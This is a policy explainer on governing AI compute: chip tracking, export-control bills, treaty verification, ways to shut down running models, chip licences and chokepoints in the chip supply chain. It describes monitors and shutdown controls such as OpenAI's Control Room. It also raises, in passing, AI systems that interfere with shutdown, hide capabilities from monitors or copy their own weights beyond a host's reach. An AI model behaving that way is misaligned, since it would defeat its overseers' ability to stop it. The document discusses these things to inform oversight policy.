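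By 30 November 2026 Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia has sold millions, so this is a few per cent at most, and companies that volunteer for tracking are unlikely to be smugglers. On that day Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. It gave no start date, as Voltgrid News points out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security will use the records in its audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*.

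The announcement does not cover American cloud companies or any foreign buyer that does not rent out its chips, such as a university, a bank or a manufacturer. A smuggler could set up such a buyer. Because the plan is company policy and not law, Nvidia decides who counts as a neocloud, what happens to one that refuses, and whether to continue at all. The penalty for refusing is likely to be commercial, since cloud companies in Southeast Asia must reportedly join a monitoring programme before Nvidia will make them official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

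Licensing gives buyers a stronger reason to accept the tool. Since November 2026, sellers have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped customers get approved. He also worried that the new rules would slow business with honest customers who have already passed screening. If the Commerce Department began to count the use of Fleet Intelligence in an applicant's favour, the tool would become close to compulsory for Nvidia's customers in those countries. Nvidia's software would then be part of the US licensing system without any law requiring it.

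### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would have the government make the decisions that Nvidia now makes for itself. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip exported or moved between or within foreign countries. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a detailed version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House's annual defence bill.

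Despite its reputation as a tracking law, the June text does not insist on electronic location checks. It lets the department choose from several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or stock counts at the buyer's site
- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary or another body the department trusts, provided the American company keeps secure control of the chips
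- signed and timed replies to a trusted landmark server
- anything else that shows with significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The department may set different requirements for different regions and companies. Amazon could perhaps comply by vouching for its own data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor nearby would have to accept audits or location checks. The text also does not specify who would run the landmark servers. The law would formalise dependence on Nvidia if the company ran them, but reduce that dependence if the department did.

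The department would also be allowed, but not required, to keep its own register of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and to demand the necessary information from designers, sellers and others who handle the chips. It could choose to make companies report when a check fails to confirm that a chip is in an allowed place, or when there are signs of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs.

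The deadlines are long. The right-hand column of this table assumes, as an illustration, that the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline in the June text | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The department tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| It publishes draft rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| It issues final rules, and exported chips must have a mechanism | One year | 31 December 2027 |
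| It completes a first study of stronger mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| It may require the stronger mechanisms found in that study | Up to two years after the study | End of 2030 |

These dates are deadlines, and the department could act sooner. The requirement would not cover chips already abroad by the end of 2027 unless someone moved them elsewhere. Those chips would matter less as new chips made up more of the total.

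The section does not direct the department to require a mechanism that could hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area.) But it does not prohibit kill switches either. The same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law, so the department would keep any authority it already has to demand such a feature. Under another item in the list, the Act does not order hardware changes for location checks. These checks would have to rely on whatever keys and protections the maker has already put into its chips.

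Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits are a poor substitute for surprise ones, because a company that knows the date can move evidence off the site first. "Periodic" allows random visits but does not require them. Advance notice also matters for the sample of 60 chips, since an operator with enough warning could borrow chips to replace missing ones, and only a challenge to each chip would reveal the substitution.

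Rehman was looking at the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, which required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version is looser on this point. It requires reliable verification to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress, so the department could limit what it has to require by recommending little. The department could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found that they unduly burdened American companies, did not serve national security, and left a problem with untracked foreign chips that its other powers had not solved.

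The House passed its defence bill on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). A week earlier, *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the Senate would add the Act and two other chip bills to its version. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and expected the combined text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law, although the final wording could differ from the June text on any of these points. A trade group that includes Nvidia had called the Act's tracking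 rules potentially infeasible, but Nvidia reportedly did not share that objection in private.

### China and the H20

China's government objected to chip tracking before the United States had required any. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and said American experts had described the technology for locating and disabling chips as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor or tracking features.

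Nvidia denied it, and a few days later published its general rejection of backdoors and kill switches. The company compared such features to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and would have held spare keys to. A researcher found a serious flaw in the design the following year, and the project failed. The comparison is a better argument against kill switches than against location checks, because someone who steals a key that only identifies a chip can use it to deceive the verifier but not to control the chip.

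Nvidia cannot easily prove its denial. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and outsiders cannot examine them all or read all of the firmware. Even a chip with nothing hidden in it accepts updates signed by its maker, so a buyer has to trust both what Nvidia has built and what it may send later, including under orders from the US government. Buyers would depend on Nvidia in this way even without a location check, which mainly makes the dependence visible.

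China also has a commercial reason to raise such doubts, though they can also be sincere, because it wants its companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The practical danger for location verification is that customers who dislike tracking will switch to chips that Nvidia cannot track, which is partly why the June text includes a waiver.

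### Why a treaty would need a different verifier

For export controls, only the US government needs to be satisfied that American chips have not gone to a prohibited country, so a system run by an American company and audited by an American agency may be good enough. A treaty between the United States and China to limit the training of powerful AI would need verification that satisfies both governments and covers chips that are never exported. The June text exempts chips inside the United States, which would be among the first China wanted to check.

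China would have little reason to trust Nvidia's records of where AI chips are. Nvidia is subject to American law and holds the signing keys, so it could omit some chips or falsely certify others, and Chinese officials could not detect this from the signatures alone. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei's records, so if each country's chipmaker vouched for its own side, neither government could verify the other's claims.

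Location checks also cannot show that a register is complete, because they reach only registered chips. Suppose a country has 5 million chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and leaves 100,000 of them (2%) unregistered. Every registered chip could pass its checks while the unregistered ones, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, performed about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, three times California's threshold. To find such a gap, inspectors would have to compare the register with factory output, which for Nvidia's chips means records from TSMC in Taiwan.

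The country under inspection may also worry that a tool reporting the location and activity of its chips could show a rival where its most important data centres are. The data might reveal a military project or help someone choose targets for an attack. Each side therefore needs to know that the equipment reports accurately and reveals nothing beyond what the treaty allows.

Arms-control experts have worked on the same problem with nuclear warheads. A radiation detector supplied by the inspectors might reveal the weapon's design to them, while one supplied by the host might be rigged to give the answer the host wants. In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway designed and developed a detector together that would show only whether an object passed the test. One way to build trust in such equipment is to make many identical units, install some at random and let the other side take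 the rest apart. If the host had rigged 5 of 20 units and the inspectors dismantled 10, they would miss all five less than 2% of the time.

This only works if the inspectors can recognise a rigged unit when they open it, which is plausible for a simple device made with older technology but much less so for an AI chip. That is a good reason to put the treaty's measuring equipment outside the chip, in a separate device that both sides have designed and examined. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. A flaw in Nvidia's keys would directly undermine only the approach that uses the chips' security features.

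Much of the technology for monitoring AI chips under a treaty still needs development and testing. Inspectors could start much sooner, without having to trust either country's chipmaker, but they need permission to enter sites, and governments are reluctant to give it for their most sensitive ones.

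## Shutting AI systems down through the companies that run them

If inspections or chip records reveal a dangerous AI system, somebody still has to stop it. A running model needs software that passes it requests, chips, a network connection and electricity. Different companies control these, so a government that wants to stop a model could turn to its developer, the cloud company that hosts it, the chipmaker, the network operator or the power supplier.

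### Five ways to stop a running model

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, counted from the moment the company decides to act.

| Company | How it can stop the model | Speed | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Refuses requests to the model | Seconds to minutes, if it has built a system for this | Little, since it can pick one user, job or model |
| Cloud host | Suspends the account or turns off the machines | Minutes to hours | Usually the customer's other work |
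| Chipmaker | Withholds a permit that the chips need | Days to weeks, but no such system exists for AI chips yet | Everything on those chips |
| Network operator | Disconnects the data centre | Minutes to hours | All other traffic on the connection, while the model itself keeps running |
| Power supplier | Cuts the electricity | Hours to days, if the site has generators | The whole building |

The developer can shut down an AI system most precisely because requests normally reach the model through the developer's software. A host is less precise because it usually cannot read what its customers run, but it can act against a developer's wishes. Heim and colleagues give the example of a host disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

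Disconnecting a data centre cuts the model off from users and the internet. It can also block the developer's own stop command if the staff who send it work elsewhere, so they should send the command before the data centre is disconnected.

Cutting the electricity to a large data centre does not shut it down immediately, because it has batteries and usually diesel generators with fuel for a day or more. Turning those off requires the host's cooperation or entry to the building. A sudden disconnection can also disturb the grid. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in northern Virginia dropped off the grid at once after a power-line fault, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down.

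### OpenAI's Control Room

Developers run models internally long before the public can use them. In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping these research jobs, which also forms part of the safety measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job that uses a model's output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the steps:

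1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job itself.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If it does not, the software refuses the request.

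The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions. The stop should take at most 35 seconds, and OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

Deciding to stop a job can take much longer than stopping it. OpenAI halts the process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. An ambiguous alert could leave a job running for about 50 times as long as the technical delay. Some triggers skip this wait. For example, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Refusing further output from a model does not by itself end ordinary programs the model has already started.

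If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests from the jobs it covers until the service is working again. OpenAI can accept this because the research can be delayed. Its public services, which many businesses rely on from minute to minute, have separate arrangements for withdrawing a model.

Control Room carries out OpenAI's decisions about its own jobs. It gives no power to regulators or to the cloud companies that own many of the machines. Comparable figures from other developers and from hosts are hard to find. Cloud contracts commonly let the host suspend a customer who creates a security risk, but they do not usually commit the host to acting within a set time. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks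 below limits they had set. The pledge includes little about how fast they could stop a model that is already running.

### Who could order a shutdown

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to shut down every copy they controlled. Cloud companies would have had to be able to shut down machines rented by customers with enough computing power to train such a model. State officials would have needed a court order to force a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the state's later SB 53 has no shutdown requirement.

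The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now in the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. It would apply only to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and, counting their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Non-commercial and academic providers would be exempt.

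The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by the AI that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds involve no immediate harm, such as when an AI system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction or hides a capability from its monitors, so the Secretary could act before a disaster.

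The company would have to comply with the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and notify users where it could. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The fine for disobeying could reach $20 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than stopping its main product. The government could also ask a court to force it to comply.

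The bill's effect on cloud companies depends on what they sell. Amazon sells access to other developers' models, and might qualify as a covered company if it earned enough from doing so. A neocloud that rents out bare machines probably would not, so the bill would give Homeland Security no clear power to order it to switch off a customer's model. The bill was with the House Committee on Homeland Security in early September (Goryachev, 2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

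The European Union already has a related power under Article 93 of its AI Act, which Goryachev lists as in force since 2 August 2026. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it. A provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission may first hold talks with the provider, Article 93 is better suited to removing a product from the market than to stopping a model within the hour. It also does not apply to the company that hosts the model.

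The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency. The minister could order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems in it, according to the text in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Backbench amendments rarely pass without government support. The bill already allows directions to be given to regulated companies, and in February the Liberal Democrat David Chadwick proposed that these explicitly include orders to disable hardware or software, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). The bill was in the House of Lords in late August.

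An order to shut down an AI system achieves little if the company cannot carry it out. Written evidence to the UK Parliament criticises the British bill for not requiring companies to have the technical capability for a safe shutdown. The American bill does require this, and it also directs Homeland Security to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. These options matter because an official who can only do nothing or cut off every user will probably hesitate to act.

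### One host or three

An order to shut down a model is more likely to stop it completely if few companies host it. Suppose each host has a 95% chance of complying within an hour, independently of the others. With one host, the order has a 95% chance of stopping the model in that time. With three, all of which must comply, the chance is 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 86%. With ten, it is about 60%.

But with a single host, one refusal leaves the whole model running, which in this example happens one time in twenty. If three hosts split the model's work equally, one refusal leaves a third of it running, and all three fail to comply only about one time in 8,000.

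Whether a partial shutdown is useful depends on the danger. If criminals are using a model for thousands of automated cyberattacks, removing two thirds of its capacity should reduce the damage. If the model is trying to copy itself to other computers, shutting it down at the last host may matter as much as shutting it down at the first.

Hosts may not act independently, though. If all three waited for the same court ruling, they would behave much like one.

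Adding a second way to stop the model helps more than finding a more reliable host. If the developer can also stop every copy, with a 95% chance of success regardless of what the hosts do, the order fails only when the developer and at least one of the three hosts fail. This raises the chance of a full stop from 86% to over 99%. The benefit disappears if the developer and the hosts share a reason to refuse, as they might if the hosts own part of the developer.

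### Chips that need a fresh permit

Chip licences could stop a model even if its developer and host both refused to shut it down. Each licence would let a chip do a set amount of work, after which the chip would need a new licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts. A meter counts the chip's work, for example in operations or clock cycles. The licence, a small signed file, sets how much work the chip may do. A throttle slows or stops the chip when that allowance runs out.

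Before accepting a licence, the chip makes three checks:

- The signature must match the issuer's public key, which the maker has stored in the chip, so the operator cannot forge a licence.
- The licence must name that particular chip, so the operator cannot use it on others.
- Its number must be higher than that of the last licence used, so the operator cannot use it twice.

The chip does not have to be online, since the operator can obtain the file elsewhere and load it. The issuer can also stop a chip without finding it, because a smuggled chip would run out of allowance wherever it was, whereas location checks alone would leave it working. Intel has sold a commercial version of the idea, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock extra processor features.

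The more operations a licence allows, the longer a chip can keep running after the issuer refuses to renew it. A chip that averages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would use up a licence for 10<sup>21</sup> operations in about 29 days. If the issuer refused to renew the licences of 30,000 such chips just after topping them up, the chips could still perform 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Licences that lasted one day would reduce this to about 10<sup>24</sup>, but an outage of more than a day at the issuer would then begin to shut down every chip that depended on it.

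A hospital could lose an AI service that reads scans because of a fault at a licence issuer it had never heard of. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design in which chips without a valid licence fall to 1% of their normal performance, so a service that needs 20 chips would need 2,000 to keep up. If hospitals owned their chips, regulators could give them long licences at little risk, because fifty chips running for a year would perform about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, far below the European threshold. But many hospitals use services that run in large shared data centres, where a long licence would cover far more computing than the hospitals need.

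Armed forces are a harder case because they need many more chips and may have to keep operating after an enemy cuts their communications. They are unlikely to accept chips that stop working unless a foreign company or government renews a permit. If they used unlicensed chips or issued their own permits, the system would place no outside limit on military AI.

O'Gara and colleagues treat the choice of who issues the licences as a policy question. Nvidia could issue them, which would add to the power it already has over its chips. A national regulator could issue them instead, or several governments could jointly approve each one. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to let one party have the power to disable their chips.

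The licence issuer has to protect its private key for as long as the chips are in use, because anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. The designs store the matching public key in memory that nobody can change. This prevents tampering, but it also means the public key can't be replaced if the private key leaks. If the issuer lost the private key, no chip could get a new licence after its allowance ran out. Chipmakers could reduce both risks by storing a few spare public keys in each chip from the start.

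The hardware researcher James Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small locks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. According to Ansari, each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100. An attacker would have to defeat locks throughout the chip, although each lock would be more exposed than it would be inside a single sealed enclosure.

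None of this is ready to use. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without working prototypes, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, wide coverage would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Adoption may take less than four years, since most of the world's AI computing power is now less than a year old. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make chip licences part of a proposed global "pause button" for AI training, but accept that the hardware mechanisms still need research and investment.

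### Copies beyond the host's reach

A shutdown order may arrive after someone has copied the model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer that in about 13 minutes, which is within the hour allowed to the hosts in the earlier example. In 35 seconds, it could transfer only about 4% of the file. Hosts can gain time by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 100 megabits a second, the same copy would take 22 hours.

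The recipient may need only one server with eight recent AI chips to run the copy. Control Room could not stop it there, because the recipient could use software that does not check for permission. Under the American bill, an AI system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights counts as a loss of control, so an escape could trigger an order. But that order would go to the company the weights came from, which may no longer control every copy.

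Many customers also run AI on their own machines, often using models whose developers have published the weights. A developer can stop offering the weights, but it cannot delete the copies people already have. The American bill requires Homeland Security to consider how companies release weights when deciding which models to cover, but it does not create a way to recall them. Unless the chips themselves need licences, a government that wants to stop those copies from running has to find and deal with each owner individually.

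## The few companies that make advanced chips and chip-making machines

AI chips are easier to control at the few factories that make them than after thousands of buyers have them. A government could get the chipmakers, or their suppliers of machines, memory and design software, to count new chips, refuse orders, or withhold parts, service and updates. No government has yet used these companies to enforce a safety limit on AI, so the cases below come from trade disputes and national security policy. A safety limit would rely on the same companies and controls.

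### Why the suppliers are hard to replace

ASML's position comes from optics. The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 at best. ASML's older immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so they print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Its standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, so they print lines about 12 nanometres wide. To produce EUV light, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors,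 so a competitor would have to match ASML's suppliers as well as ASML itself.

A chipmaker without EUV can print finer lines by splitting a pattern over several DUV exposures. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes processors for Huawei this way. Each extra exposure takes machine time and can be slightly misaligned, so the factory gets fewer working chips from the same equipment.

Samsung and Intel also buy EUV machines, but TSMC leads them because it is better at getting a high share of working chips from the machines, which takes years of practice. A customer that wanted to leave TSMC would have to adapt its design to another manufacturer's process, which typically takes more than a year for a large AI chip.

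High-bandwidth memory is hard to make because it consists of stacked layers, all of which must work. If each of a stack's 12 layers has a 99% chance of being made and joined correctly, 89% of stacks work, but at 95% per layer, only 54% do. Even Samsung, one of the world's largest memory makers, reportedly needed about 18 months to get the 12-layer version of one generation of this memory through Nvidia's tests.

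Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, sell most of the software for designing advanced chips. The software checks that a layout of tens of billions of transistors obeys the rules of a particular factory, and the company that runs the factory certifies which programs do this reliably. A newcomer therefore needs TSMC's cooperation as well as good software. Control over design software is still the easiest of the four to get around for a while, because installed or pirated copies keep working.

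### Counting chips at the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because so few factories make them. Chipmakers print many chips on one disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut it into pieces called dies. An inspector could estimate a factory's output as:

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

A chip factory could hide some of its output by underreporting its yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with 60 large AI dies, and 70% of the dies work. It produces 420,000 working dies. If it reports a yield of 60%, an inspector who counted only wafers would expect 360,000, and the factory could divert the other 60,000 each month without creating a discrepancy. Yield is also one of the numbers chipmakers guard most closely.

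Inspectors could detect the false report by checking the memory makers' records. If each processor needs six stacks of memory, the hidden dies would need 360,000 extra stacks a month, and only three companies could supply that many. This check works as long as the memory makers are honest and there is no large stockpile of memory. Inspectors could also watch the test machines that sort good dies from bad ones.

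### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

A correct count does not identify the real customer. US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since September 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC informed the US Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

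The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. If Huawei could turn all of them into working processors, at roughly 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, they could match about 600,000 chips that run 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. TSMC had the complete design, and an AI processor is recognisable from its size and memory connections, but the company apparently failed to establish who had ordered it.

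The Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers from 11 November 2024. In January 2025 it told factories outside China to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer vouches for it or a trusted packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Packaging companies can check what the designer has declared because they mount the bare chips in their housings. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more.

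### Withholding design software

On 23 May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began sending letters to the three design-software companies, saying they needed licences to supply China. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services. In April, China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. After talks in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States would lift its countermeasures as the metals began to arrive. The Bureau withdrew the licence requirement on 2 July.

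Designing an advanced chip takes years, so a 40-day break could do little to Chinese chip output, but it did affect the suppliers. In September 2025 Synopsys said the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China and contributed to a poor quarter. The officials who issue the licences also negotiate over trade, so they could trade away a safety measure that used the same licences just as quickly.

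### Withholding parts and service

Chip-making machines need much more maintenance than design software. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, keep staff at customers' factories full time to calibrate machines and replace parts. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's most advanced factories, but Dutch and Japanese toolmakers still are.

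A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would close that gap. It would direct American officials to ask allies to require licences for servicing equipment at listed Chinese facilities, "with a licensing policy of denial". Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, the United States could impose its own through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. Senators planned to add the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and a vote was expected in mid-December, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026).

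China has about 343 of ASML's immersion machines. 虎嗅网 explains that "servicing" in the bill includes remote work, software updates, repairs, training and help adjusting a process, so ASML could not get around a ban by keeping its engineers at home. Without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect all the affected tools to be unusable within a year.

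ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, and the factories could hire them. Parts are the bigger problem. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, for example, and ChinaTalk says RSLaser, a Beijing company, might replace the foreign suppliers. Nobody seems to know how well such substitutes would work across hundreds of machines.

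Even if the ban worked as intended, it would take effect slowly. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, American controls could start around the end of May 2027, and yields would begin to fall between mid-2028 and late 2028. A ban this slow could limit how many chips China makes at the end of the decade, but it could not stop a training run already under way.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warns that ending service for the company's machines in China would push the country to build its own maintenance industry and permanently end ASML's influence there, 虎嗅网 reports. He has a financial reason to oppose a full ban, which could cost ASML 14–15% of its revenue, an estimate that IO+ attributes to the company's finance chief and 虎嗅网 to Bank of America. But he is probably right that the loss of influence would be permanent. ASML can threaten to stop servicing the machines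 only while it still services them, and that work also lets its engineers see how the factories use them.

A sudden end to ASML's service in China would hurt buyers elsewhere as well as ASML and China. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out that China's two main memory makers rely heavily on ASML, so a cutoff would reduce their output and push up memory prices elsewhere during a shortage. American cloud companies would be among the buyers paying more.

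The Dutch government also disputes Washington's right to make the decision. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the United States was not ASML's boss. The Netherlands already requires licences for some DUV exports and prefers to decide case by case. ASML's machines contain enough American technology that the company might comply with Washington anyway, which could break Chinese rules against obeying foreign sanctions.

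### Disabling machines from a distance

ASML may also be able to stop some machines immediately. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (May 2024) reported that both companies had ways to do this if China attacked. American officials had privately raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. When the Dutch government asked, ASML assured officials that it could shut down TSMC's machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion.

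The evidence that EUV machines can be shut off remotely is thin. The sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, according to the Bangkok Post's version of the story. The shut-off would use the same remote access that ASML uses for the machines' regular updates. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that an invasion would make the factory "non-operable", but he did not mention a switch. TSMC might not need one, because its factories rely on a constant supply of foreign parts and materials, and EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

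Such a switch would stop an invader from using TSMC's factories, but everyone else would also lose the chips those factories make. Chips already sold would keep working. The remote connection also creates a risk in peacetime, because a hacker who took control of it might be able to halt most of the world's advanced chip production.

### Nexperia and the limits of commanding a headquarters

The Dutch government took control of a different chip company in autumn 2025. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap parts such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use by the hundred in each car. On 30 September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law, the Goods Availability Act, to give himself the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. The ministry announced this on 12 October and said it feared that Nexperia's technology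 and production were leaving Europe. An Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng.

The minister had no power outside the Netherlands. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of the chips from those wafers to Dongguan in China for packaging. On 4 October China's commerce ministry banned exports from the Chinese plant. Within weeks Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada. Other manufacturers could make similar parts, but carmakers have to test replacements before using them.

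China began to allow exemptions in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and Karremans suspended the order on 19 November. By then Nexperia's European side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the two sides of the company continued to dispute control of the plant. ASML could face a similar split, because the Dutch government can give orders to the company's headquarters in Veldhoven, but its service engineers in China are subject to Chinese law.

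### Control lost after the factory gate

Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into servers, so somebody has to trust those companies' staff and paperwork too. Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, is one of them. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Taiwan sales manager named Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and a contractor named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to CFO Dive, the three are accused of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Super Micro is not a defendant.

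According to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), prosecutors allege that the three sold servers with Nvidia chips to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China. They also allege that the group set out dummy servers to deceive auditors. If so, an inspector who only counted servers would not have noticed that the real ones were gone.

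Liaw pleaded not guilty in April and still denied the charges in October (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun changed his plea and admitted four counts (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Chang was not in American custody in April. The judge had set the trial for 2 November but postponed it after Super Micro disclosed a grand jury subpoena, which Liaw's lawyer said might produce evidence for the defence (Fortune, 2026). Super Micro has dismissed some employees for breaking its rules.

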